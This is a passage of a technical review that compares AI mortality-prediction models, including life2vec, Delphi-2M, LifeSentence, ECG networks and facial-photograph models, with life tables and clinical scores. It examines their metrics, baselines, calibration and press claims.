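For *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues took data for 2008 to 2015 from two registers. The labour register records every taxable income a resident receives, such as a salary, student grant or pension, with details like job type, industry and municipality. The patient register records the diagnosis for each hospital contact and whether the contact was urgent.

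Each entry becomes a short "sentence" of code words, called tokens. A job in archiving and copying, for example, becomes the token POS_9210. Numbers also become tokens, so income has 100 tokens, one for each percentile. The whole vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, including 704 for diagnoses and 359 for job types. Every entry also includes the person's age at the time and the number of days since 1 January 2008. An opening sentence gives the person's sex, month and year of birth, and whether they come from Denmark or abroad. Each person's history is a string of up to 2,560 tokens in date order. About 1% of people had longer histories, and the researchers dropped their earliest entries.

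Training had two stages. The first, pretraining, used no information about who died and consisted of two exercises:

- **Masking.** The researchers picked 30% of the tokens in a sequence at random. They replaced most of these with a blank, swapped some for random tokens and left the rest alone. The model had to work out the original tokens from the surrounding ones.
- **Reordering.** In 10% of cases they shuffled the events, either by reversing the whole sequence or by swapping random pairs, while leaving the dates in place. The model had to recognise whether the order was genuine.

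Pretraining gives each token a position in a 280-dimensional space, where tokens that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The 100 income tokens started out as arbitrary labels but ended up in order from the lowest percentile to the highest. The token for stomach cancer lies near those for lung and colon cancer.

In the second stage, the researchers replaced the output layers used for the exercises. The new layers combine all the tokens in a person's sequence into one summary and convert it into a probability of dying in the four years after 1 January 2016. The sequences stop on 31 December 2015, so they contain no information from the forecast period.

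The death task covered 2,301,993 people aged 35 to 65 who were living in Denmark on that last day and had at least 12 income records in 2015. Savcisens and colleagues left out younger people because they rarely die and older people because their risk is high anyway. The preprint, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023), gave the ages as 30 to 55 in one place and 35 to 55 in another. The number of people is the same in both versions, so the preprint's ages are probably errors.

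### The corrected correlation and the area under the lift

Some people left Denmark or disappeared from the registers before the four years ended, so nobody knows whether they died. Savcisens and colleagues therefore used positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the known deaths as one group and everyone else as "unlabelled". Ordinary scores would be slightly wrong because correctly flagging a missing person who had died would count as a false alarm.

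Their main score is a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The two variables are whether the model flagged a person and whether the person died. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms, FN for missed deaths and TN for survivors the model did not flag,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

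The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The worked example in the first section, with 140 correct flags, 980 false alarms and 60 missed deaths among 10,000 people, has an MCC of 0.27.

Ramola, Jain and Radivojac published the corrected version, C-MCC, in 2019. If a share $a$ of the unlabelled group died, a model with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ flags a share $a s + (1-a)(1-c)$ of that group. The known deaths give $s$, so an estimate of $a$ is enough to solve for $c$ and calculate the score as if every outcome were known.

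The area under the lift (AUL) needs no cut-off for flagging people. Sort everyone by predicted risk, go down the list from the top, and plot the share of all deaths found so far against the share of people covered. The AUL is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who died ranks above a randomly chosen person from the whole group, dead or alive. With a base rate of $\pi$, it is therefore tied to the AUC:

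$$\text{AUL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\pi + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives the full results, from a test on 100,000 people whom the models had not seen in training:

| Model | C-MCC (95% interval) | AUL | Corrected balanced accuracy | Corrected F1 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 (0.410 to 0.422) | 0.845 | 0.788 | 0.443 | 8.4 million |
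| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 (0.361 to 0.378) | 0.834 | 0.778 | 0.395 | 1.5 million |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 (0.332 to 0.348) | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.345 | 8.4 million |
| Logistic regression | 0.149 (0.142 to 0.155) | 0.735 | 0.639 | 0.201 | 2,000 |
| "Life tables" | 0.059 (0.051 to 0.066) | 0.650 | 0.555 | 0.161 | 3 |
| Random guess | −0.005 (−0.011 to 0.002) | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.132 | – |
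| Predicting the commoner outcome for everyone | 0 | 0.497 | 0.5 | – | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who die, and is high only if both are high. The recurrent network processed the same sequences as life2vec, one event at a time. The feed-forward network and the logistic regression used only counts of each token.

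### What the life-table row hides

On the main score, life2vec does seven times as well as the "life tables" baseline. That baseline is a logistic regression on age and sex with three parameters, not a published life table.

The logistic regression baseline ranks people about as well as a real life table would. It assumes that the log odds of dying rise linearly with age, which is nearly true between 35 and 65, as the Gompertz law implies. The regression's AUL of 0.650 converts to an AUC of about 0.66, compared with about 0.67 for age alone in the US life table over the same ages.

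The regression does much worse on the correlation score, because that score needs a yes-or-no forecast and the researchers set the cut-off at a probability of 50%. In an actual life table, nobody between 35 and 65 has a four-year risk anywhere near 50%, so the table would flag no one and score 0. The regression flagged people only because Savcisens and colleagues had resampled the training data until deaths and survivors were about equally common. They trained all the models on the same batches.

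Resampling also changes what the probabilities mean. If a model learns from equal numbers of deaths and survivors and its output is $q$, the person's real risk $r$ follows from

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate in the population. An output of 50% then means only that the person's risk equals the average for the group. The supplement has an example of a man or woman who survived and whom the model had given a probability of 0.23. With a base rate of 2.2%, the figure for these ages in the US life table, this becomes a real risk of about 0.7%.

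Even that conversion is rough, because it assumes the model was well calibrated on the resampled data and ignores the training procedure's adjustment for unlabelled people. Neither the article nor the list of figures and tables in its supplement includes a calibration test. life2vec's outputs are therefore useful for ranking people but not for estimating their chances of dying.

The test sample also had an unusually high death rate. Random guessing flags half of the people who died and half of everyone else, so its F1 is $\pi/(\tfrac{1}{2}+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the death rate. The reported F1 of 0.132 for random guessing implies a death rate of 7.6%, more than three times the 2.2% in the US table, although Danes live longer than Americans. The supplement calls the sample "semi-random", so the researchers probably oversampled people who died.

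The base rate affects some of the scores. Life2vec's results, with the test sample's base rate of 7.6%, imply a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 88%, very close to the worked example in the first section. About a third of the people the model flagged in this sample died. In a population where 2.2% die, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about one in nine flagged people died, and the MCC would be about 0.25 instead of 0.41. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is safer to apply to other populations. By the conversion above, the AUC is about 0.87 for life2vec, 0.86 for the recurrent network, 0.85 for the feed-forward network and 0.75 for logistic regression, compared with 0.66 for age and sex.

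### The 11% and the 78%

Savcisens and colleagues state that life2vec outperforms the baselines by 11%. That figure is its improvement over the recurrent network only, from about 0.37 to 0.41 on the correlation score, and not a gain in accuracy over life tables. Its lead over the network in AUC is about 0.01.

The 78% figure in news reports is the model's balanced accuracy. Scientific American described the model as "more than 78 percent accurate" at predicting mortality over four years, which readers would naturally take to mean that 78% of the forecasts were right. The sensitivity and specificity above imply that about 87% were right in the test sample, but predicting that everyone would survive would have been right more than 92% of the time. DTU's *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023) says that such models can "even estimate the time of death", but life2vec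 only estimates whether a death will fall within one four-year window.

Most of life2vec's advantage over predictions from age and sex alone comes from the data rather than the language-model design. The feed-forward network, given only counts of events, had an AUC of about 0.85, and reading the events in order added at most about 0.02. Savcisens and colleagues did not expect life2vec to beat the recurrent network. They value it mainly because the same pretrained model can be adapted to other questions, such as personality or emigration.

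They also retrained the model on parts of the data, which shows where the information is:

| Data | C-MCC | AUL |
|---|---|---|
| All labour and health records | 0.413 | 0.845 |
| Health records and reduced labour records | 0.375 | 0.837 |
| All labour records, no health records | 0.319 | 0.809 |
| Reduced labour records, no health records | 0.278 | 0.782 |

The reduced labour records leave out industry, sector, job type and employment status, and contain mainly income, tax bracket and municipality. With these and the background details, the model still ranked people much better than age and sex did. Caswell found that income explains only about 3% of the variance in lifespan, but eight years of income records show changes as well as levels, and a sudden drop in pay can be a sign of illness. The full labour records also contain sick leave, which raised the predicted risk in the supplement's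 example.

The comparison lacks a baseline that a doctor or an insurer would use: age and sex plus a few facts about health, such as a count of serious diagnoses. The logistic regression had thousands of counts and did much worse than the feed-forward network with the same input. But in the Health and Retirement Study, Badolato and colleagues found standard statistical models about as accurate as machine learning. A short, carefully chosen list of predictors might have closed some of the gap in Denmark too, but the table doesn't show how much.

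life2vec's performance also varied with age and sex, which the section on fairness covers, and with time. It caught a larger share of the deaths that came soon after the end of 2015 than of those that came later. Among the people it considered safest, the five deaths nearest to or within that group were two accidents, a brain cancer, a cervical cancer and a heart attack. Savcisens and colleagues would expect job and hospital records to give little warning of any of these.

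### Delphi-2M and daily rates of death

Delphi-2M avoids several of these problems because its output is a rate. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It also represents a life as a sequence, here of first diagnoses with the age at each. Its other inputs are sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol consumption. The researchers inserted "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years, so that the model updates its estimates during long healthy periods.

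The design is that of GPT-2, an early model in the family behind ChatGPT, with 2.2 million parameters. GPT-2 predicts which word comes next. Delphi-2M predicts which diagnosis comes next and also when, by giving a daily rate $\lambda_i$ for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. The chance that event $j$ comes first, and the chance that it happens within $t$ days, are

$$P(j \text{ first}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad P(T_j < t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_j t}$$

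Delphi-2M's rate for death is a hazard, the quantity that underlies a life table. A 52-year-old with the average yearly risk in the 2024 US table, 0.45%, has a daily rate of about 0.0000124, which can be compared with Delphi-2M's rate for a person of that age. The formula assumes that rates stay constant until the next event, which is reasonable only for short periods, and the "no event" tokens keep the periods short.

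Shmatko and colleagues used the rate of each event by sex and single year of age among Biobank participants as their baseline. For death, this amounts to a life table for that population. It is harder to beat than a national table because it already reflects the better health of volunteers. Delphi-2M's estimates for asthma stayed close to the baseline curve, so the model added little to age and sex. Its estimates for death spread widely around the baseline.

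The researchers tested how well Delphi-2M ranked people by risk by comparing people of the same sex within five-year age bands. This removes nearly all the advantage of knowing age, which alone would have an AUC of only about 0.54 within such a band, given a typical Gompertz slope. Delphi-2M's AUC averaged about 0.76 across all diagnoses and was 0.97 for death in both sexes.

That number is much higher than life2vec's 0.87, but the two tests measure different things. Delphi-2M's test uses the prediction made at the last entry before the death, which may be a fatal diagnosis from weeks earlier. In one participant, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the estimated death rate almost ten-thousandfold. Recognising that such a person is likely to die soon is easier than identifying which people aged 35 to 65 will die in the next four years. Shmatko and colleagues note that next-event predictions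 often reflect acute illness. When they made the model predict ten years ahead, the average AUC across diagnoses fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

The researchers also tested Delphi-2M with a one-year gap, using records up to a cut-off date to predict events in the second year after it. The model predicted death better than the Charlson and Elixhauser indices, which score patients by the serious diseases they already have. The life2vec study lacked this kind of comparison, which shows that a sequence of diagnoses contains more information about death than a standard summary of them. For diabetes, however, a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted better than the model.

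#### Calibration and the healthy volunteers

Shmatko and colleagues tested calibration. Within each five-year age band, they grouped people by predicted rate and compared the prediction with the observed event rate. The two agreed closely.

That agreement holds for Biobank participants, who are better educated and more affluent than the British population. People also had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. For both reasons, the death rates that Delphi-2M learned are lower than national estimates from the Office for National Statistics. The model can therefore be well calibrated for the volunteers and still predict risks that are too low for the general public. Recalibrating against a national life table might correct the average but would not fix errors that differ from person to person. Data for people over 80 are also sparse, and the researchers do not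 consider the model reliable at those ages.

Some of the model's patterns come from how the Biobank collected its data. Records from hospitals and family doctors were not available for every participant and period. For people with one hospital diagnosis on record, the model predicted rates of other diseases found only in hospital records that were, on average, ten times as high. Part of this difference is real, because sick people go to hospital, and part arises only because the Biobank had hospital data for them.

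#### The test in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, without changing any of its parameters. They used diagnoses up to the start of 2016 to predict events in 2017. The model had no information on smoking, drinking or weight because the Danish registers don't include it. The average AUC across diagnoses was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test, and mostly the same diseases were easy to predict in both countries.

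This is a demanding test because the two countries record illness differently and the Danish data cover an entire population, while the model learned from volunteers. The loss of 0.02 in AUC is small, but the figure is an average over 796 diagnosis codes, most of them much harder to predict than death, so it is weak evidence of how well the model predicts death in particular. AUC also doesn't measure whether the death rates learned from healthy volunteers were too low for Danes.

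### LifeSentence

Training life2vec from scratch took the records of millions of people, which few countries can supply. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, instead tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an openly available language model with 24 billion parameters, on data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They used data from 52,485 of the 65,606 people in their dataset for tuning and from the other 13,121 for testing. They wrote each event as a line of ordinary words, such as the start of a job as a mechanical engineer at age 24. The language model already encoded much about how apprenticeships relate to certificates and how illnesses relate to age, so it had less to learn from the tuning.

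One task was to predict which of 20 types of event would happen next in a person's life, and at what age. LifeSentence got the type right in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the best baseline, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. LifeSentence got both the type and the age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

When the next event was death, LifeSentence predicted it in 29.8% of cases and XGBoost in 10.3%. Death was still among the hardest events for every model to predict. When LifeSentence missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead, which makes sense because illness often comes before death.

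The 29.8% is a form of sensitivity. Without the number of times the model wrongly predicted death, there is no way to tell what such a prediction would mean for a person who received it. The task also has no time horizon, so the next event might be a month or fifteen years away. The test includes only cases in which the survey recorded a next event, so a person who went on living without any recorded change does not count as a survivor.

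Liu and colleagues compared their model with XGBoost, logistic regression and three neural networks, but not with a life table. XGBoost and the logistic regression had age and sex as inputs, so they could have learned what a life table contains. An ordinary life table could not do the whole task, because it has no rates for marriages, new jobs or diagnoses. A baseline using rates for all 20 event types by age and sex, like the one for Delphi-2M, would have shown how much of the 29.8% came from the higher death rate at older ages.

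LifeSentence can also generate the rest of a person's life, and the ages at death in these generated futures closely follow the real distribution. A life table also reproduces this distribution, without any information about who will die when. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives a single future for each person, without calibrated probabilities, and they think this should be fixed before anyone uses it for individuals. Until then, nobody can calculate a Brier score for its forecasts of death or compare them with a life table's on equal terms.

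### Why these scores fit with the surveys

Savcisens and colleagues present life2vec as evidence against the pessimism that followed the Fragile Families Challenge, and argue that with detailed enough data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their strongest evidence is that life2vec reached an AUC of about 0.87, compared with about 0.66 for age and sex alone. The gain over age in the Health and Retirement Study was probably much smaller. Up-to-date records of work and illness clearly improve predictions a lot.

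Life2vec's results appear to conflict with those of studies such as Breen and Seltzer's, whose models explained 1.3% of the variation in lifespan. The MCC is a correlation, so its square is a share of variance explained, and life2vec's MCC of 0.413 corresponds to 17%. Some of the difference comes from the extra deaths in life2vec's test sample. At a base rate of 2.2%, an MCC of 0.25 would explain about 6% of the variance.

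The full ranking should predict better than a flag, though, because a flag does not distinguish a person just above the cut-off from one far above it. If life2vec's risks were perfectly calibrated, and the logarithms of the odds followed bell curves of equal width among those who died and those who survived, an AUC of 0.87 would correspond to a skill of about 13% relative to giving everyone the same risk. Age alone has a skill of about 1% in this age range. The model would therefore remove far more of the uncertainty than a life table can, but about 87% would remain.

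The choice of outcome matters even more than the choice of score. life2vec predicts whether someone dies within four years, while Breen and Seltzer predicted the age at death. In the 2024 US life table, 2% of people aged 52 die before 56, and they live about 29 years less on average than the others. The variance of remaining lifespan at 52 is roughly 125 squared years (a standard deviation of about 11 years), and the difference between these two groups accounts for about 16 of that. Even someone who knew exactly which 52-year-olds would die within four years could therefore explain only about 13% of the variation in how long they all had left.

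A model that removes 13% of the uncertainty about the four-year outcome would therefore explain about 13% of that 13%, or less than 2% of the variation in lifespan. This rough estimate is too low insofar as people at high risk who survive the four years also tend to die early, and too high insofar as some of life2vec's skill comes from age differences between 35 and 65. But it is close to the 1.3% that Breen and Seltzer found, even though life2vec had eight years of detailed records ending the day before the forecast began, while their models had a few census answers from decades earlier.

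Shmatko and colleagues gave Delphi-2M the records of more than 63,000 people up to age 60 and had it generate one possible future for each. In the first year, 17% of the diagnoses it generated were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, its accuracy was below 14%. The researchers write that chance strongly influences these predictions and that the same history can lead to a range of outcomes.

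## Models built on hospital records, heart tracings and photographs of faces

Delphi-2M's forecasts for individuals became less accurate over twenty years, but hospital staff rarely need to look that far ahead and want to know who may die tonight, this month or before a course of treatment ends. Clinical models usually cover these short periods, and their developers compare them with bedside scores, which work very differently from a life table.

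### Why death is easier to predict among patients

A hospital patient's illness has often already begun, and staff have measured its signs within the past few hours. The forecast covers days or months, so new accidents and diseases have little time to make it wrong. Deaths are also more common among hospital patients than in the general public, so a prediction that a patient will die is right more often, as it was for the 80-year-olds in the worked example.

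Illness also makes age, the life table's main predictor, less predictive of death. In the general population, ten more years of age multiply the death rate by about 2.3 (a Gompertz slope of 0.085). Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, studied 38,211 people who had radiotherapy in the Boston area between 2008 and 2023, nearly all for cancer. In this group, ten more years of age multiplied the death rate by only 1.19. People with metastatic cancer, which has spread from where it began, died at 5.8 times the rate of people whose cancer had not spread.

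High AUCs in hospital studies should be interpreted cautiously because, as with age ranges, the score depends on the mix of patients. A large hospital treats both people who are dying and people recovering from routine operations, and these groups are easy to tell apart. The AUC usually falls when everyone in the test has the same serious disease.

### Bedside scores

Intensive care units commonly use a score called APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation). In its second version, from 1985, staff take the worst values of 12 measurements from the first day, such as blood pressure and kidney function, and give points for each abnormal value. They add points for age and for serious chronic illness. A logistic regression turns the total $A$, which can reach 71, into a risk $R$ of dying in hospital:

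$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = -3.517 + 0.146\,A + 0.603\,S + w$$

Here $S$ is 1 after emergency surgery and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is a weight for the diagnosis. With $S$ and $w$ at zero, a score of 10 gives a risk of 11% and a score of 20 gives a risk of 36%. Age adds no points up to 44 and six points from 75 onwards, so the oldest patients have 2.4 times the odds of death of the youngest with the same other points. In the 2024 US life table, the yearly risk of death at 80 is 21 times the risk at 40.

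SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) leaves out age. It scores each of six systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys.

Ordinary wards use early warning scores, which need only measurements that a nurse can take in a few minutes. According to *Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality*, the first score used five measurements, and later versions adjusted the points to match clinicians' knowledge of which values precede a crisis. The National Early Warning Score is now the most used in the Copenhagen region. In its current version, NEWS2, an alert patient breathing ordinary air would score 9 with a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 93% (2), a pulse of 115 (2), a systolic blood pressure of 98 (2) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1).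 The threshold for an emergency response is 7.

An 85-year-old and a 30-year-old with these readings both score 9, whereas a life table would give them very different risks and ignore the readings. Combining the two methods is an obvious improvement. Candel, Nissen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Development and external validation of the International Early Warning Score* by adding age and sex to a vital-signs score for emergency patients. A machine learning model that beats an early warning score that omits age may do so partly because it uses age, which is easy to record.

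### Hospital records

*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018) is the best-known attempt to use a patient's whole record. Researchers at Google and two university hospitals, in San Francisco and Chicago, trained neural networks on the records of about 216,000 adults who had been in hospital for at least 24 hours. Instead of picking predictors by hand, they gave the networks everything in date order, including prescriptions, test results and the text of doctors' notes.

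One task was to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether the patient would die during the stay. The model's AUC was 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other. The baseline, an "augmented" early warning score based on a logistic regression with 28 factors, had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.86.

The researchers also counted how many patients a team would have to examine for each death the model correctly predicted. At the first hospital the figure was 7.4 for the neural networks and 14.3 for the baseline, and at the second it was 8.0 and 15.4. The networks roughly halved the false alarms, but even with an AUC of 0.95, about 86% of the patients they flagged at the first hospital left the hospital alive. Deaths in hospital are fairly rare, often occurring in fewer than 5% of patients, even among those admitted through an emergency department.

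Much of the lead over the baseline came from the additional data. A regression in the supplement that used the full record instead of 28 factors reached about 0.93 and 0.91. The neural networks beat this regression by about 0.02 and the early warning score by 0.07 to 0.10. life2vec's results were similar, with a large gain from detailed data and a small one from the more elaborate design.

A 2019 review of 71 clinical studies, led by Evangelia Christodoulou, also found no average difference in AUC between machine learning and logistic regression, after excluding comparisons with a high risk of bias. In those excluded comparisons, machine learning appeared to be ahead. *Early Identification of End‑of‑Life Risk at Emergency Department Triage* (Yuan, 2026) compared XGBoost with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. XGBoost's AUC varied least across demographic groups, while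 LASSO's specificity was more balanced. Both did worse among the oldest patients.

Neural networks still have a practical advantage over regressions because they can read the raw record, which saves people much of the work of deciding how to summarise thousands of irregular entries. But the record also reflects the staff's judgement. A doctor who suspects that a patient is dying orders different tests and writes different notes, so a model can score well partly by detecting that suspicion. The AUC doesn't show how much of the score comes from this and how much from new information.

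### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test takes minutes, and hospitals have stored millions of tracings. In 2020 a team at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, reported in *Nature Medicine* on a neural network that used the voltage tracings to predict death from any cause within a year. They trained it on about 1.17 million tracings from 253,000 patients. It had an AUC of 0.88 when tested on 169,000 other patients, of whom 14,207 (8.4%) died within the year.

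Age probably explains a good part of that. The shape of the tracing changes with age, so a network can estimate age from the tracing alone. Age alone had an AUC of about 0.85 among people aged 20 to 90 in the life table's population. It should predict death less well among people whose doctors ordered a heart test, for the same reason as among the radiotherapy patients.

The Geisinger team's better evidence comes from 45,000 patients whose tracings a physician had read as normal. The AUC in this group was still 0.85, so the network distinguished levels of risk among patients with the same diagnosis. But the patients differed in age, which must account for some of the 0.85.

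More recent work aims to predict death over shorter periods and with simpler equipment. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* evaluates MEDI-AI, which combines an electrocardiogram with vital signs to predict death within a day among emergency patients. It runs on the device and can use a photograph of a printed tracing instead of the digital signal. The same article cites a review of early warning scores in which studies reported discrimination much more often than calibration. Good discrimination may be enough for a ward that only has to decide which patients to check first.

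### Photographs of cancer patients

Accurate predictions usually require data that are difficult to collect. Jawad, Shaker and colleagues, who used blood tests from patients admitted urgently in Denmark, describe a choice between simple scores that perform poorly and advanced ones that are hard to use on a ward (*Development and validation of prognostic machine learning models*). Photographing a patient's face takes seconds, and many hospitals already do it for identification.

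Haugg and colleagues, at Mass General Brigham in Boston, trained a network on 40 million unlabelled photographs of faces. They hid 75% of each picture and had the network reconstruct it, so it learned the structure of faces without any medical information. They then adapted the network into two models. FAHR-FaceAge estimates how old a person looks, and FAHR-FaceSurvival ranks cancer patients by risk of death.

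For the second model, the researchers used photographs and survival times of about 34,000 radiotherapy patients. They trained it to give the higher score to whichever of two patients died sooner. The score, between 0 and 1, ranks patients but is not a probability.

The study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. The test covered 3,820 other patients, and 虎嗅网's *看面相断生死，AI居然真做到了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main counts. Within 90 days, 64 of the 122 patients with scores above 0.9 had died (52.5%), compared with 20 of the 975 with scores below 0.1 (2.1%). Because the top group had only 122 people, its death rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 44% to 61%.

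A life table would have predicted deaths badly in these patients. If they were all 65, close to the median age, it would give each a 90-day risk of 0.3%, or about three deaths in the lowest group and fewer than one in the highest. But oncologists would not use a life table for people having radiotherapy, because they know the type of cancer, whether it has spread and whether the treatment aims to cure or only to relieve symptoms.

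#### How much the face adds to the diagnosis

Haugg and colleagues tested this with Cox models. The table compares the death rate in each band of scores with the rate in the lowest band, before and after adjustment for age, sex, race, cancer site, treatment aim, year and radiation technique. The figures come from the 2025 preprint, and the published version has almost the same result for the top band (3.23).

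| Score | Death rate relative to lowest band | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.58 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 4.29 | 2.24 |
| 0.75 and above | 8.73 | 3.22 |

After adjustment, the ratio for the top band falls from nearly nine to just over three. On the logarithmic scale that Cox models use, this means nearly half of what the face score captured was already in the patient's file. The remaining threefold difference is still large, similar to the ratio of 3.4 between palliative and curative treatment after the same adjustment.

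The adjustments leave out performance status, oncologists' routine rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, from fully active to confined to bed. It predicts survival well and is probably the item in a patient's file that overlaps most with how ill the person looks. Until researchers adjust for it, the threefold ratio is an upper estimate of how much a photograph would add to what a doctor who has met the patient already knows.

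The model's C-index was 0.72. The C-index extends the AUC to survival times and is the chance that, of two patients, the one who died sooner had the higher score. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 across subgroups by age, race, sex and cancer type. The same kind of network reached 0.66 without training on the 40 million faces, so most of the model's ability to rank patients came from the clinical photographs, but the 40 million faces added a useful part.

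In their preprint, Haugg and colleagues report a higher median score for women (0.357) than for men (0.214), although the death rate in the test group was 24% higher for men. Either they swapped the two figures or the score overstates women's risk relative to men's.

#### Looking older than one's age

The other model, FAHR-FaceAge, is easier to compare with a life table because its output is in years. Its average error was 5.1 years on public photographs of people presumed healthy. The researchers subtracted each patient's real age from the model's estimate and tested whether the difference predicted death.

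How old patients looked to the model in photographs modestly predicted their death rate. After adjustment, patients who looked at least five years older than they were had a 21% higher death rate than the rest, and those who looked at least five years younger had a 17% lower one. Looking ten years older than their actual age raised patients' death rate by 14%, as did actually being ten years older, which supports the idea that the model measures something like biological age. But both kinds of age mattered little in these patients compared with the type of cancer. Having lung cancer rather than breast cancer multiplied the death rate by almost 14.

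The difference between apparent and real age had a C-index of 0.57 by itself. Among Dutch radiotherapy patients aged 60 and over, FAHR-FaceAge had an AUC of 0.66 for death within three months, only slightly higher than the 0.63 for real age.

Haugg and colleagues consider the two models complementary because they rely on different parts of the face and their outputs correlate only weakly. But in the Dutch data, adding facial age to the survival score hardly improved the fit, lowering the AIC (lower is better) from 26,563 to 26,560.

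Mass General Brigham reported in 2025 that an earlier version, FaceAge, judged cancer patients to look about five years older than their age on average, and that it predicted short-term survival in palliative radiotherapy better than clinicians did. The same group has since measured how fast faces age, using two photographs of each of 2,279 patients taken during treatment, and reports that faster ageing was associated with shorter survival. A change over time is in principle more informative than a single photograph, because it removes the effect of some people having always looked older or younger than their age.

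Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist who helped lead these studies, would like doctors to use apparent age when they choose treatments. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) suggests that a patient who is biologically young for their age might have more aggressive treatment and a frailer patient might have gentler treatment. Making that choice requires more than a forecast of survival, because a patient who looks old may die sooner under either treatment. The studies do not show which treatment would help that patient more.

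Rice (2026) reports in *AI analyzes a single photo to predict cancer patients' risk of death* that the public can now try one of the tools with a selfie, but experts in the article warn that the technology is not ready for clinical use. The evidence is even weaker for healthy people, because the links with survival were found in patients having radiotherapy.

### Photographs in an emergency department

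Researchers at the University of Copenhagen trained a model on nearly 28,000 photographs of patients with all kinds of illness. The photographs came from Herlev Hospital's emergency department, where staff sometimes photograph patients to avoid mixing them up. A preprint appeared in February 2026, and *Nature Communications* published the article at the end of November.

The model gives separate risks of death within one day, one week and one month, according to IT之家's *丹麦最新研究：只靠一张面部照片，AI就有望帮患者预测死亡风险* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. The account also says the model estimates the likely time of death, but these three risks do not give a date.

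Morten Scheibye-Knudsen, the senior author, says the model was 34% better than the early warning score at predicting early deaths, but he did not name the measure in that statement. If he meant the AUC, the early warning score's AUC must have been below 0.75, because a 34% increase from anything higher would exceed the maximum of 1. A 34% gain in another measure, such as the share of flagged patients who die, would be less impressive.

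The choice of baseline also favours the photographs. Early warning scores leave out age, which a photograph of a face roughly reveals. Older emergency patients are more likely to die within a month than younger ones with the same vital signs, so a model with access to age should predict better even if it used nothing else in the face. The International Early Warning Score, which does include age and sex, would be a stricter test, and a score that also included known diseases would be stricter still. According to IT之家, the model was particularly good at recognising heart disease, chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, which a patient's record would usually already include.

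Among patients whom staff had classed as low risk, the model identified a subgroup with more than 13 times the risk of death. *Ett bilde avslører risikoen for død* (Hole, 2026) describes them as people whose pulse and blood pressure gave little reason for concern. A new source of information would be most useful for these patients, because the existing score provides no further information about their risk.

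The ratio is hard to interpret without a base rate. If 0.3% of low-risk patients die within a month, a subgroup with 13 times that risk would have a risk of about 4%, and 24 out of 25 people in it would survive the month. That might justify an extra blood test or another hour of observation, which is roughly what the researchers propose, but it would not justify telling patients that they are likely to die.

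Scheibye-Knudsen compares the model to experienced doctors, who can often see at a glance that someone is seriously ill. Doctors call this impression the "clinical gestalt" (Petersen, 2026, *Ny KI forutser tidlig død ut fra ett enkelt bilde*). A doctor's impression of the same patient could also serve as a baseline for the model. An early warning score contains almost none of that impression, so a model could beat the score and still add nothing for an experienced doctor at the bedside.

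Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model highlight the nose and forehead in the patients at highest risk. In the Boston survival model, the influential regions were the bridge of the nose and the area under the eyes. These maps don't show which features within a region influenced the model. It may have used sunken eyes or grey skin, which would fit the medical explanation, or an oxygen tube under the nose, which would indicate only that staff had already recognised a breathing problem.

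### Remaining lifespan from a portrait

Only one of these image studies used a life table as its baseline. Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images*, tried to predict from a person's portrait on Wikipedia how many years they had left to live. They started with an existing collection of people who died between 1990 and 2022 and kept 5,672 sharp colour photographs with exact dates of death.

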